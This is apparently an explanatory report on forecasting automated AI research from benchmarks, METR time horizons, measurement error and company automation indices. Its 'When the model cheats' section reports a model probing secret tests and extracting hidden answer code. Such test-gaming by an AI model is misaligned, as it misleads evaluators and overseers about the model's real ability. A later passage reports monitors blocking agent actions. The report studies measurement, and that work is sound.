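First, an AI indicator can improve faster than research does because benchmarks cover only part of the work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmark designers need tests they can run quickly and regularly, which limits them to clean, closed-ended tasks. Its main example is GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, which hundreds of experts worked on. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts soon after the benchmark's release, but the economic effects of AI remained muted.

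Slow adoption could explain that gap just as well as a flaw in the benchmark. The author's next experiment is more informative because he was trying to use the models. He gave AI agents three tasks from his own job at Epoch AI.

- **Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model.** The agent made a working site, but many of its predictions differed vastly from those of the real model.
- **Write an article from survey data.** After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, he would still rather have started again from scratch.
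- **Copy a finished article into a publishing system.** One agent transferred the main text and then made up the footnotes.

One person ran this experiment, spending up to an hour on each of the three tasks with models from early 2026, and newer models may well pass all three. The experiment still shows that a model could match experts on a carefully designed benchmark while failing at ordinary work. The author thinks forecasters will usually expect automation too early if they reduce a job to one task and predict when AI will do that task. For instance, once AI can write good interview questions, the hard part becomes asking a good follow-up during the interview.

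### Bottlenecks

Stages that AI doesn't speed up can hold back the whole project, as the full computing queue did in the invented laboratory. Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup as 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s), where f is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times as fast that share goes. If 40% of the work goes ten times as fast, the overall speedup is 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or 1.56 times. If 80% does, it is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or 3.6 times. Even infinitely fast AI would raise these speedups only to 1.7 and 5 times.

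The formula assumes that the stages happen one after another, that the project involves the same work as before, and that the part AI doesn't speed up takes as long as it used to. Real projects can break these assumptions and go slower or faster than the formula predicts. If checking AI's work lengthens the human part from 20% of the original time to 30%, the second speed-up falls from 3.6 to 2.6. But if researchers use quickly written code to rule out bad ideas before running an expensive experiment, the part AI doesn't speed up directly shrinks too, and the speed-up is larger.

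Software development has the best data on how much of a gain at one stage carries over to the next. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools privately. The table shows how much activity rose among developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

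| Stage | Activity compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files edited | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A forecaster watching commits would have seen a 180% rise, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps had grown overall across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

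Their model of the process resembles Amdahl's law. If an earlier stage produces s times as much and people put the same effort into the next stage, that stage's output grows by a factor of

[θs^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on what it receives, and σ measures how easily extra material can make up for a shortage of human effort. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the expression has the same form as Amdahl's law, with θ in place of f. Demirer and colleagues estimated σ at 0.25, which means extra material is even harder to substitute for human effort. With θ at 0.8 and s at 10, output grows by a factor of 1.7, compared with 3.6 under Amdahl's law.

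This probably exaggerates the long-run bottleneck, because people who spend less time coding can spend more time reviewing. Counting releases also misses improvements in what each release contains, so developers who put twice as many features into every release would show no gain in the release count. The study is also observational, though Demirer and colleagues found no sign that adopters were already speeding up before they got the tools.

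### When the indicator becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. AI developers have strong reasons to target benchmarks, since high scores attract customers and investors. A company can raise its scores by making a model better at research or by training it on problems that look like the test. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product. They suggest adding a second measure, such as time spent on the seller's website, because it is harder to improve both without improving the outcome. Leaked and faulty tests can also inflate scores, but Goodhart's law applies even when a test is secret and marked perfectly.

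*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company that made an indicator into a target. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests (sets of changes accepted into the shared code) per engineer within a year. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after they adopted AI, using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for other changes at the company.

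The company hit its target in the tenth month. The average number of pull requests per active developer per month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. That increase includes the effects of changes that reached everyone at the company, whether or not they used AI. After removing those effects, He et al. estimated that AI had increased pull requests by a factor of about 1.46, and some of their other methods gave lower estimates.

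Developers don't seem to have inflated the number of pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and bug fixes and new features increased faster than pull requests overall. Longer working time explained at most a fifth of the gain. The size of pull requests is weak evidence, though, because AI can produce extra lines with almost no effort from the developer. He et al. acknowledge that none of their checks measures what the added code accomplishes.

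The target also left out code review, which the number of merged pull requests doesn't measure. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, so there was no sudden drop in quality, but problems that make code harder to maintain could take years to appear.

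### Ability that goes unused

A model may be able to do a task long before that ability makes much difference to anyone's work. In data from He and colleagues, developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first started using AI, but was up 50% after three months and had roughly doubled after nine. Developers may have been learning to use the tools, but the models also improved during those months, and the study couldn't separate the two effects.

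The gains also depended on the age of the code repository. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the estimated increase was 12%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A benchmark made of small, new projects would miss this difference.

Cost can also keep a company from making full use of an AI's abilities. Between July 2025 and April 2026, a software company's monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Each pull request therefore cost more than ten times as much in AI fees. The company could presumably afford this, but an AI company has to weigh every agent against the experiments that could run on the same chips.

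### From software to research

The software studies are useful for forecasting automated AI research because much of the work is the same. Researchers write code, other people check it, and someone decides what to do with the result. A large increase in the amount of code written is likely to lead to smaller increases in the later steps, at least while people still do them. At Anthropic, staff reported productivity gains much larger than the speed-up in benchmark progress, which fits this pattern.

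Some evidence suggests that code review at AI developers is under the same pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the study weighted its figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very active accounts caused it. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell for every type of pull request, so people seem to be checking all code less closely. Public repositories may differ a lot from the private code that companies use to train their best models.

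The exact numbers from software probably don't carry over to AI research. An app takes time to find users, whereas an AI company can use a better training method as soon as it has one. But AI researchers may have to wait weeks for a computing cluster, which ordinary software developers rarely do. Research results also vary much more in value than software releases. One good idea can contribute more than a hundred routine experiments, so the amount of code or number of experiments may be a poor measure of progress.

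The bottlenecks also may not be permanent. The company that He and colleagues studied dealt with its shortage of reviewers by giving most of the reviewing to AI. If AI reviewers are good enough, that bottleneck will disappear, and more of the gain should reach the final product. A forecaster who treated Demirer and colleagues' 30% as a fixed discount would then underestimate the improvement in the final product.

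### When an indicator understates the outcome

Prentice's fourth condition can also fail in the other direction, when a treatment helps patients in ways that the surrogate doesn't record. *Estimating long-term treatment effects* tested the surrogate index on nine long-running trials in development economics and found that it underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. The paper suggests that missing surrogates are part of the reason.

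Lists of research tasks have a similar gap because they describe how people do research, and AI systems might do it differently. Suppose one in ten of a good researcher's ideas works, compared with one in a hundred of an AI system's. The AI would do badly on any test of choosing ideas, but if it can try twenty times as many, it will find twice as many that work. This requires experiments that take little time and compute, and a reliable way to recognise success, so it would probably work better for speeding up a piece of code than for training a large model. Agents could also split a month-long project among themselves, as Ajeya Cotra suggests.

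Under Amdahl's law, the outcome can also catch up suddenly. If AI does its share of the work 100 times as fast, raising that share from 95% to 99% of the original time makes the whole project about three times as fast. On a graph of AI's share of the work, that increase would look like a line flattening near the top.

Finally, the public may see the indicator late. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that Cotra is concerned because companies choose when to announce their scores and could keep much stronger models to themselves. In the most worrying case, a company would release products slightly better than its competitors' while using its best model to build the next one. Cotra suggests that companies publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, whether or not they have a product to launch.

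## How do forecasters handle error in the measurements?

An indicator can have a sound link to automated research and still mislead a forecaster because its recorded value is wrong. How much more data can help depends on the mix of random and systematic error. Suppose every reading is off by the same systematic error B, plus a random error with a typical size of σ. The average of n readings then has a typical error of

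√(B² + σ²/n).

If the bias B is 10 points and the random noise σ is 20, averaging four readings reduces the typical error to about 14 points. Averaging a hundred reduces it to about 10, but more data can't reduce it below 10.

The same error can be random for one purpose and systematic for another. METR's suite probably includes some tasks that happen to suit AI models unusually well. If METR built a new suite for each model, the resulting error would vary from model to model and appear as scatter on the graph. But METR gives every model largely the same tasks, so the error carries over from one model to the next, and extra runs don't remove it.

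A systematic error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that changes over time is worse, because it looks like faster or slower progress.

### Why noise flattens a slope

Suppose a forecaster has past data on test scores and on how much each model sped up researchers, and fits a straight line to predict the speed-up from the score. Let x be a model's true score and y the speed-up, with y = a + bx plus some unrelated scatter. The forecaster doesn't see x, only the recorded score w = x + u, where u is a random error unrelated to anything else. The usual method of fitting a line, least squares, gives a slope of

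cov(w, y)/var(w),

where cov and var stand for covariance and variance. The error has no effect on the top of this fraction, which equals b × var(x), because u is unrelated to y. But it does add to the bottom, since var(w) = var(x) + var(u). The fitted slope is therefore

b × var(x)/(var(x) + var(u)).

Statisticians call the fraction after b the reliability. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the errors have a standard deviation of 5, the variances are 100 and 25, and the reliability is 100/125, or 0.8. A true slope of 1 then appears as 0.8. Collecting data on more models makes the forecaster more confident in the wrong slope without correcting it.

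Error in the scores flattens the line relating speed-ups to scores. The models with the highest recorded scores tend to be those whose scores were raised by error, so their speed-ups are smaller than their scores suggest. The reverse holds for the models with the lowest scores.

Forecasters correct the slope by dividing it by the reliability, which they usually estimate by measuring the same models twice. The correlation between the two sets of measurements equals the reliability if their errors are independent and equally large. But two runs on the same tasks don't have independent errors, so their correlation makes the indicator look more reliable than it is.

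### When to correct the slope

Correcting the slope is sometimes a mistake. Suppose the past models' true scores had a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the errors had a standard deviation of 5, and the outcome equals the true score. The correction then raises the line's slope from 0.8 to 1.

| New reading | Uncorrected line | Corrected line | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, from a similar model with the same error spread | 66 | 70 | 66 |
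| 70, from a similar model with no error | 66 | 70 | 70 |
| 70, from a similar model with an error spread of 10 | 66 | 70 | 60 |
| 150, from a new generation centred on 150 | 130 | 150 | 150 |

In the first row, a reading of 70 is probably high partly because of luck. The uncorrected line already allows for this because measurement error flattened its slope, so it predicts best as long as new models and their errors resemble the old ones. If the error grows or shrinks, the forecaster needs the corrected slope and a new estimate of how much luck contributed to the reading. In the last row, the reading is high because the whole generation of models is better, so an allowance for luck based on the old models is far too large.

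Most forecasts of automated research are like the last row, since they concern models far beyond those in the data. Correcting for measurement error makes sense there, but in this example it makes the slope's standard error 25% larger. It also doesn't show whether the relation stays linear beyond the data, which is usually a bigger worry.

### Noise in a time horizon

In METR's graph of horizons, the horizon is the fitted variable, the one that the line predicts. The predictor is the date on which the developer announced the model, and nobody has to estimate that. With v for the error in the logarithm of a horizon and t for the date, the fitted slope is on average

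b + cov(v, t)/var(t).

If the error is unrelated to the date, the second term is zero on average. Noise then scatters the points around the line and makes its slope more uncertain, but doesn't flatten the line. When measurement error is as large as the natural scatter between models, the uncertainty is about 41% wider than it would be with perfect measurements.

An error that grows with a model's ability also grows over time, because newer models are generally better. Suppose true horizons double every four months, or three times a year, and measurements overstate them by an additional half a doubling each year. The graph will show 3.5 doublings a year, which is a doubling time of 3.4 months. The points will still lie on a straight line, so forecasters can't detect the error from the graph.

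ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis, treating the human completion times as uncertain. The intervals around the horizons widened by 14%, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. METR may also have had stronger testers on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested because only METR has the data. Stronger testers would finish sooner, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and the newest models' horizons too low. True growth would then be faster than the graph shows.

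Noise in the human times does flatten the slope one step earlier in METR's method, when METR finds each model's horizon by fitting a curve that predicts success from human time. METR (2026) used tasks with several timings to estimate that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the true time. Where a researcher guessed the time, 80% of guesses fall within a factor of 4.

Noise in the recorded task times makes the success curve too shallow, which lowers the 80% horizon. It can also raise the 50% horizon of the best models. Tasks whose recorded times are too high are more likely to rank among the longest in the suite, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded. METR found little effect on 50% horizons for models released before Claude Opus 4.5. For the newest models as of March 2026, it roughly estimated that correcting for the noise would lower the 50% horizon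 by 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

Random error in the task times causes an error in the time horizons that grows with ability, which distorts the trend, though probably only slightly. METR's estimates rise from 3.6 minutes for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is 7.6 doublings. If the last estimate were 30% lower, there would be about half a doubling fewer, and the average doubling time would be about 7% longer.

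### How precise is one horizon?

In January 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. The top of the interval was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times with the previous set of tasks, largely because METR had raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest, so the horizons of the strongest models depend most on the tasks with the least reliable timings.

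Even the measured times may be biased. METR averages only the successful attempts, and people who gave up might have needed much longer. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. The testers' unfamiliarity with each project has the opposite effect, making horizons look too long, and nobody knows whether the two errors are the same size.

The enlarged suite also shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. A forecaster who compared an old graph with a new one could easily mistake the shorter doubling time for an acceleration in AI progress.

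In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Strong models succeed at most of the tasks in the suite, so their curves reach 50% only near or beyond the longest tasks, and making those curves shallower raised their 50% horizons. For weak models, the penalty tended to lower the 50% horizon. Together, these errors made progress look slightly faster than it was.

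The corrected curve is still sensitive to odd details in the data. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its results. The curve's shape requires near-certain success at very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

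### When the model cheats

Cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a much larger problem. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests checked. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up, and Sol's measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs with cheating.

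| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not meaningful on this suite |

The lowest and highest figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress at a doubling time of four months. None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats at a task might have been able to solve it without cheating, so counting every cheating run as a failure may understate its ability. Counting these runs as successes credits the model for a trick that wouldn't produce useful research. Leaving them out avoids the choice but removes several of the long tasks that matter most.

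METR considered none of the figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to assess one model, but a forecaster can't then use the judgement as evidence that the trend has continued.

METR has since published an update with longer tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues warn in its title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A 40-hour week would be 1.3 doublings above the 16-hour minimum for Claude Mythos Preview, which fits the existing trend. But the figure is thirdhand, and the change of tasks may again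 account for part of any change in the doubling time.

### Faulty and leaked tests

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming problems that many forecasters used for 2025, has serious faults. OpenAI published an audit of it in February 2026. According to The Decoder, the audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that some of the benchmark's problems were in leading models' training data. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September.

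The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that wrote correct code every time might still score only about 84%. That could partly explain why Pimpale and colleagues and the AI Digest survey both forecast scores 6 or 7 points too high for the end of 2025. Pimpale and colleagues used an S-shaped curve that rises towards 100%. If the practical ceiling was lower, the curve would eventually overshoot, even if it fit the earlier scores well.

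Leaked problems, by contrast, can raise scores, because a model can remember the answers. We can't assume this error cancels out the error from faulty tests. Faulty tests matter most when scores get close to the maximum, and leakage may get worse as companies train on newer copies of the web. Because both errors change over time, they distort the trend in scores as well as the level.

Forecasters can look for leakage by comparing results on public and private problems. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%. For Opus 4.6, it cuts the horizon by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of that drop comes from removing RE-Bench, METR's research engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and the model also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR therefore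 suspects that a handful of tasks happened to suit this model. The comparison can't establish whether leakage caused the drop, because the public tasks are also different kinds of task from the private ones.

Scores also depend on the software that connects a model to the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with software that uses OpenAI-specific features. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral software. Either figure may be useful, but if forecasters switch from one kind of software to the other partway through a trend, the trend will show a jump that doesn't reflect a change in the model.

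### Saturated tests

Even a secret, perfectly marked test can become useless once models solve nearly all of it. Suppose a suite's longest tasks are ten that take people 20 hours each, and success falls off as tasks get longer with a slope of 0.86, as in the earlier time horizon example. A model with a horizon of 20 hours would solve five of the ten on average. With a horizon of 100 hours it would solve 8.0, and with 200 hours, 8.8. Doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 hours therefore adds less than one solved task, a difference that luck could easily hide.

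Until its November update, METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours. METR (2026), in a report on its work in February 2026, called even the enlarged version nearly saturated, weeks after its release. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that the time-horizon chart might soon be obsolete. The obvious solution is to add longer tasks, as METR did in November, but then someone has to spend weeks on each task to time it properly, or METR has to rely even more on estimates.

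### Resampling and refitting

METR groups its tasks into about 80 families of similar tasks and calculates its intervals by resampling. It draws families at random, then tasks from those families, then the model's attempts at those tasks, allowing repeats at each stage. It then fits a horizon to the sample. It repeats this many times, and the interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

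Resampling shows how much a horizon depends on METR's choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty. But resampling can't add kinds of tasks that METR never wrote, and METR's version keeps the recorded human times and the shape of the curve fixed. In a January 2026 note, one of the original METR paper's main authors complained that many people overstate how precise the horizons are.

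The intervals can also make a forecaster too cautious when comparing models. If two models attempted the same tasks, much of the error from the choice of tasks is common to both, so their intervals may overlap widely even when one model is almost certainly better. Calculating the difference between them within each resample is more informative.

Errors that resampling misses call for refitting under other assumptions. METR did this for Opus 4.6.

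| Assumption | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 hours |
| No task counts as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The adjustment for noise uses a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR can't remove the errors from its human times, so it adds more and measures how the horizon changes. On average, adding as much noise again multiplied the horizon by about 1.57, so removing the existing noise should divide it by about 1.57. The method's weakness is that it extrapolates from more noise to none. In individual simulations, the same amount of extra noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

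Most of the alternatives METR tried gave lower 50% horizons for recent models, so the published figures are probably somewhat high. Lowering a horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes removes 0.65 doublings, which delays a forecast date by less than three months if the doubling time is four months. Choosing a threshold of one year instead of one month changes the date by more.

When several methods give different answers, a forecaster can test each one on data that wasn't used to fit it. METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked its predictions for the missing family. The method that predicted best used the same slope for every AI model, which suggests that estimating separate slopes mostly adds noise. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope worked better, and then improved on it with a curve that lets a task's difficulty for AI rise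 unevenly with the time it takes people. Such tests can only compare predictions for tasks like those already in the suite, so they can't show which curve holds for tasks that take people a month.

### Readings that only set a lower limit

METR reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview. A forecaster shouldn't enter this as exactly 16 hours, because that would pull the trend down if the true horizon were, say, 40 hours. Leaving the measurement out would also discard useful information, since a horizon of at least 16 hours rules out slow trends.

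Statisticians treat such a reading as censored, meaning they know only which side of a limit the true value lies on. Support for a candidate trend then depends on the total probability it gives to values above the limit, rather than on how close it passes to a recorded value, as it would with an exact reading. A trend that predicts 5 hours for Mythos Preview would lose support. Trends that predict 40 and 100 hours would both fit well, so the reading couldn't be used to choose between them. Censoring therefore lets a forecast account for saturation but can't reveal an acceleration.

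If cheating or leaked tasks raised the score, the true horizon could be below the lower limit of 16 hours.

### One hidden ability behind many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around saturation by combining many benchmarks. It assumes that every model has a single hidden ability C and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

σ(α(C − D)),

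with the same S-shaped function as in METR's fit. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best match all the known scores together. Models don't have to take the same tests, as long as enough of them overlap.

If a benchmark has a slope of 0.3, a model 10 points above its difficulty scores about 95% and one 20 points above scores 99.8%, so the benchmark can barely separate them. A harder benchmark can, and it automatically carries more weight in the index when strong models are ranked. Random faults in individual benchmarks also partly average out.

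Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian model for estimating the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models. The Bayesian model produces many plausible sets of values for all the AI models' abilities together. The probability that one AI model is better than another is the share of those sets in which it has the higher ability. This calculation accounts for errors that the two models' estimates share.

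The index's main limitation is that it assumes a single ability. If models improve quickly at programming and slowly at judging research ideas, the index will mostly follow programming, because programming has more benchmarks. Leakage affecting many benchmarks at once would look exactly like greater ability. The index also has no natural unit, which makes a point on its scale harder to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it can combine so many benchmarks because it doesn't tie ability to an outside measure such as human time.

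Forecasters sometimes convert ECI scores into time horizons to work around the limits of METR's suite. Naam's rule of thumb is that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By this rule, a model 15 points above Mythos Preview, which Naam puts at 4 hours, would have an 80% horizon of 32 hours. If the true rate is six points per doubling, that model's horizon would be about 23 hours.

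The index is a noisy predictor in this conversion, so its errors flatten the slope. The effect is probably small, because the models differ in ability by far more than the likely error in their scores. A larger risk is that the rule may not hold beyond METR's range, because it comes from models within that range.

### Real change or noise?

When a new reading lands above the trend, a forecaster has to decide how much of the surprise to believe. A simple rule, which engineers use in a method called the Kalman filter, moves the estimate from the prediction towards the reading by a fraction

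K = P/(P + R),

where P is the variance of the error in the prediction and R is the variance of the error in the reading.

If the trend predicts a horizon of 8 hours with a typical error of 0.6 doublings, and METR then records 12 hours with a typical error of 0.9 doublings, the new reading gets a weight K of 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.9²), or about 0.31. The 0.9 figure is roughly what the interval for Opus 4.6 implies. The reading is 0.58 doublings above the prediction, so the estimate should rise by 0.31 × 0.58, or 0.18 doublings, to about 9 hours. The rule assumes that the errors are independent, and it does not correct systematic errors that affect both the trend and the new reading.

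A lasting change in the rate of progress is harder to detect than a single high reading, because a one-off jump can look the same at first. If an index normally rises 15 points a year, a jump of 5 points and a doubling of the rate both leave it 5 points above the old trend after four months. After a year, the gap is still 5 points with the jump but 15 with the faster rate. With errors of a few points in each reading, a forecaster may have to wait most of a year to tell the two apart.

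Measurement error is a concern for METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. thezvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change in the underlying rate. Adding Anthropic's newer internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, but outsiders can't repeat the measurements of those internal models.

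The comparison also splits the data at October 2025. If analysts choose a date because progress seems to pick up there, ordinary noise can look like an acceleration, so they should check that the result holds for other dates. The choice of models can also affect the trend. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's faster progress on public measures came from catching up with competitors. If so, the company's trend would steepen even if the industry's best models were improving at the same rate as before.

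## How close do present measurements come to the outcome?

Benchmarks and time horizons measure what models do on tests. During 2026, AI companies and outside groups also began to publish measurements of AI research itself, covering its extent, output and pace. Forecasters need fewer assumptions to predict automated research from these measurements than from test results. But much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, and a lot of it relies on judgement.

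### A list of research tasks

Measuring how much of AI research is done by AI requires a list of the tasks involved. Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 US jobs and the tasks in each. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first of that job's 15 tasks is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. As Epoch AI points out, that could describe almost everything an AI engineer does, so it is useless for tracking which parts AI has taken over.

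Epoch AI therefore wrote its own list, drawing on earlier literature and brainstorming. The list has over sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the research cycle at a leading AI company. The operations category, for example, covers watching training runs for faults, keeping computing clusters healthy, and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might take over its parts at very different times. It also made finer distinctions among tasks that require research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will have it.

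Epoch AI then rated each task from 0 to 5.

| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking things up or polishing text | Work much as before |
| 2 (assists) | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of the work and review everything |
| 3 (collaborates) | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
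| 4 (leads) | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 (autonomous) | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and suggests that companies could replace them with internal tests. Nobody knows which tasks AI has to take over before research speeds up sharply. If AI systems never need to write memos for colleagues, for example, a low rating for memos would be weak evidence that automation is far off.

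### Anthropic's index

Anthropic used this scale to build its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. Anthropic's own models rated the work. By this measure, AI led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and no area that Anthropic measured had reached level 5. At least 64% of the work was therefore at level 3, where people still make the decisions.

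The rise from under 1% to 26% counts only work that crossed one threshold on the scale. If many tasks were already near the top of level 3 in February, a fairly small improvement in the models could have moved all of them to level 4 at once. The index would then have risen much more than AI's actual contribution.

The result also depends on how much weight each task gets. Suppose a company's research consists of four tasks and AI leads only coding, which takes half of all working hours. AI leads 50% of the research if the company weights tasks by hours, 25% if it weights them equally, and 10% if it weights them by how much they affect a project's success and gives coding a tenth of the total weight.

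Weights based on current human hours would also shrink most where automation had gone furthest, because people spend fewer hours on coding once AI does it. Using the hours people would have needed without AI avoids this problem, but requires guessing them.

In Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such an index and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. If the rater applied the same standard in February and August, the direction of change is still informative, though the exact percentages may not be. Anthropic hopes other companies will publish comparable figures, but they would first need to agree on the weights and the rater.

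Outside evidence broadly fits the index but doesn't confirm its numbers. According to Infobae, Anthropic staff told METR during its eleven weeks at the company that research advances mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous contributions. METR also saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports roughly 15 staff interviews. Those are enough to detect a large error in the index, but too few to distinguish 26% from, say, 15% or 40%. OpenAI's count of agent workdays can't be used to check the index because it uses a different unit.

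### Other measures of extent

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures. Some concern how well people can oversee automated research, and several concern its extent. The table lists four of these and how hard Chan and colleagues think each is for a company to collect.

| Measure | Effort | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Shows which stages still need people | People may log their time carelessly |
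| Number of researchers | Low | Outsiders can estimate it | A growing company may hire while AI takes over more work |
| Capital's share of research spending | Low | Captures a shift from salaries to computing | Also rises when training runs get bigger |
| Lists of what AI may do without permission | Low | Shows how far the company trusts AI | Staff may not use every permission |

Capital's share of research spending can rise even if AI does no more of the research than before. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on researchers and $4 billion on computing power, so capital's share is 80%. If it doubles its computing budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 89%. A forecaster who also knew how the researchers spent their time could probably tell that AI wasn't doing more of the work, because the researchers' days wouldn't have changed.

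Chan and colleagues also want companies to track AI's role in high-stakes decisions. Of their measures, this is probably the most useful for studying the stage that is hardest to automate, choosing what to work on. It may also be among the most sensitive, and they suggest that governments collect it confidentially.

Anthropic's September release included figures that resemble two more of the proposed measures: how a company divides its computing power, and how often AI agents try to do something they shouldn't. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used by AI-driven research. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitor blocked one in 47,000 of their decisions, or over 21,000 of the more than a billion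 they made that month.

These numbers show that AI agents do research and engineering at Anthropic on a huge scale. They are much less useful for estimating how far AI research there has been automated, since nobody knows how many human researchers it would take to do the work of 30,000 agents.

### What does a fourfold gain mean?

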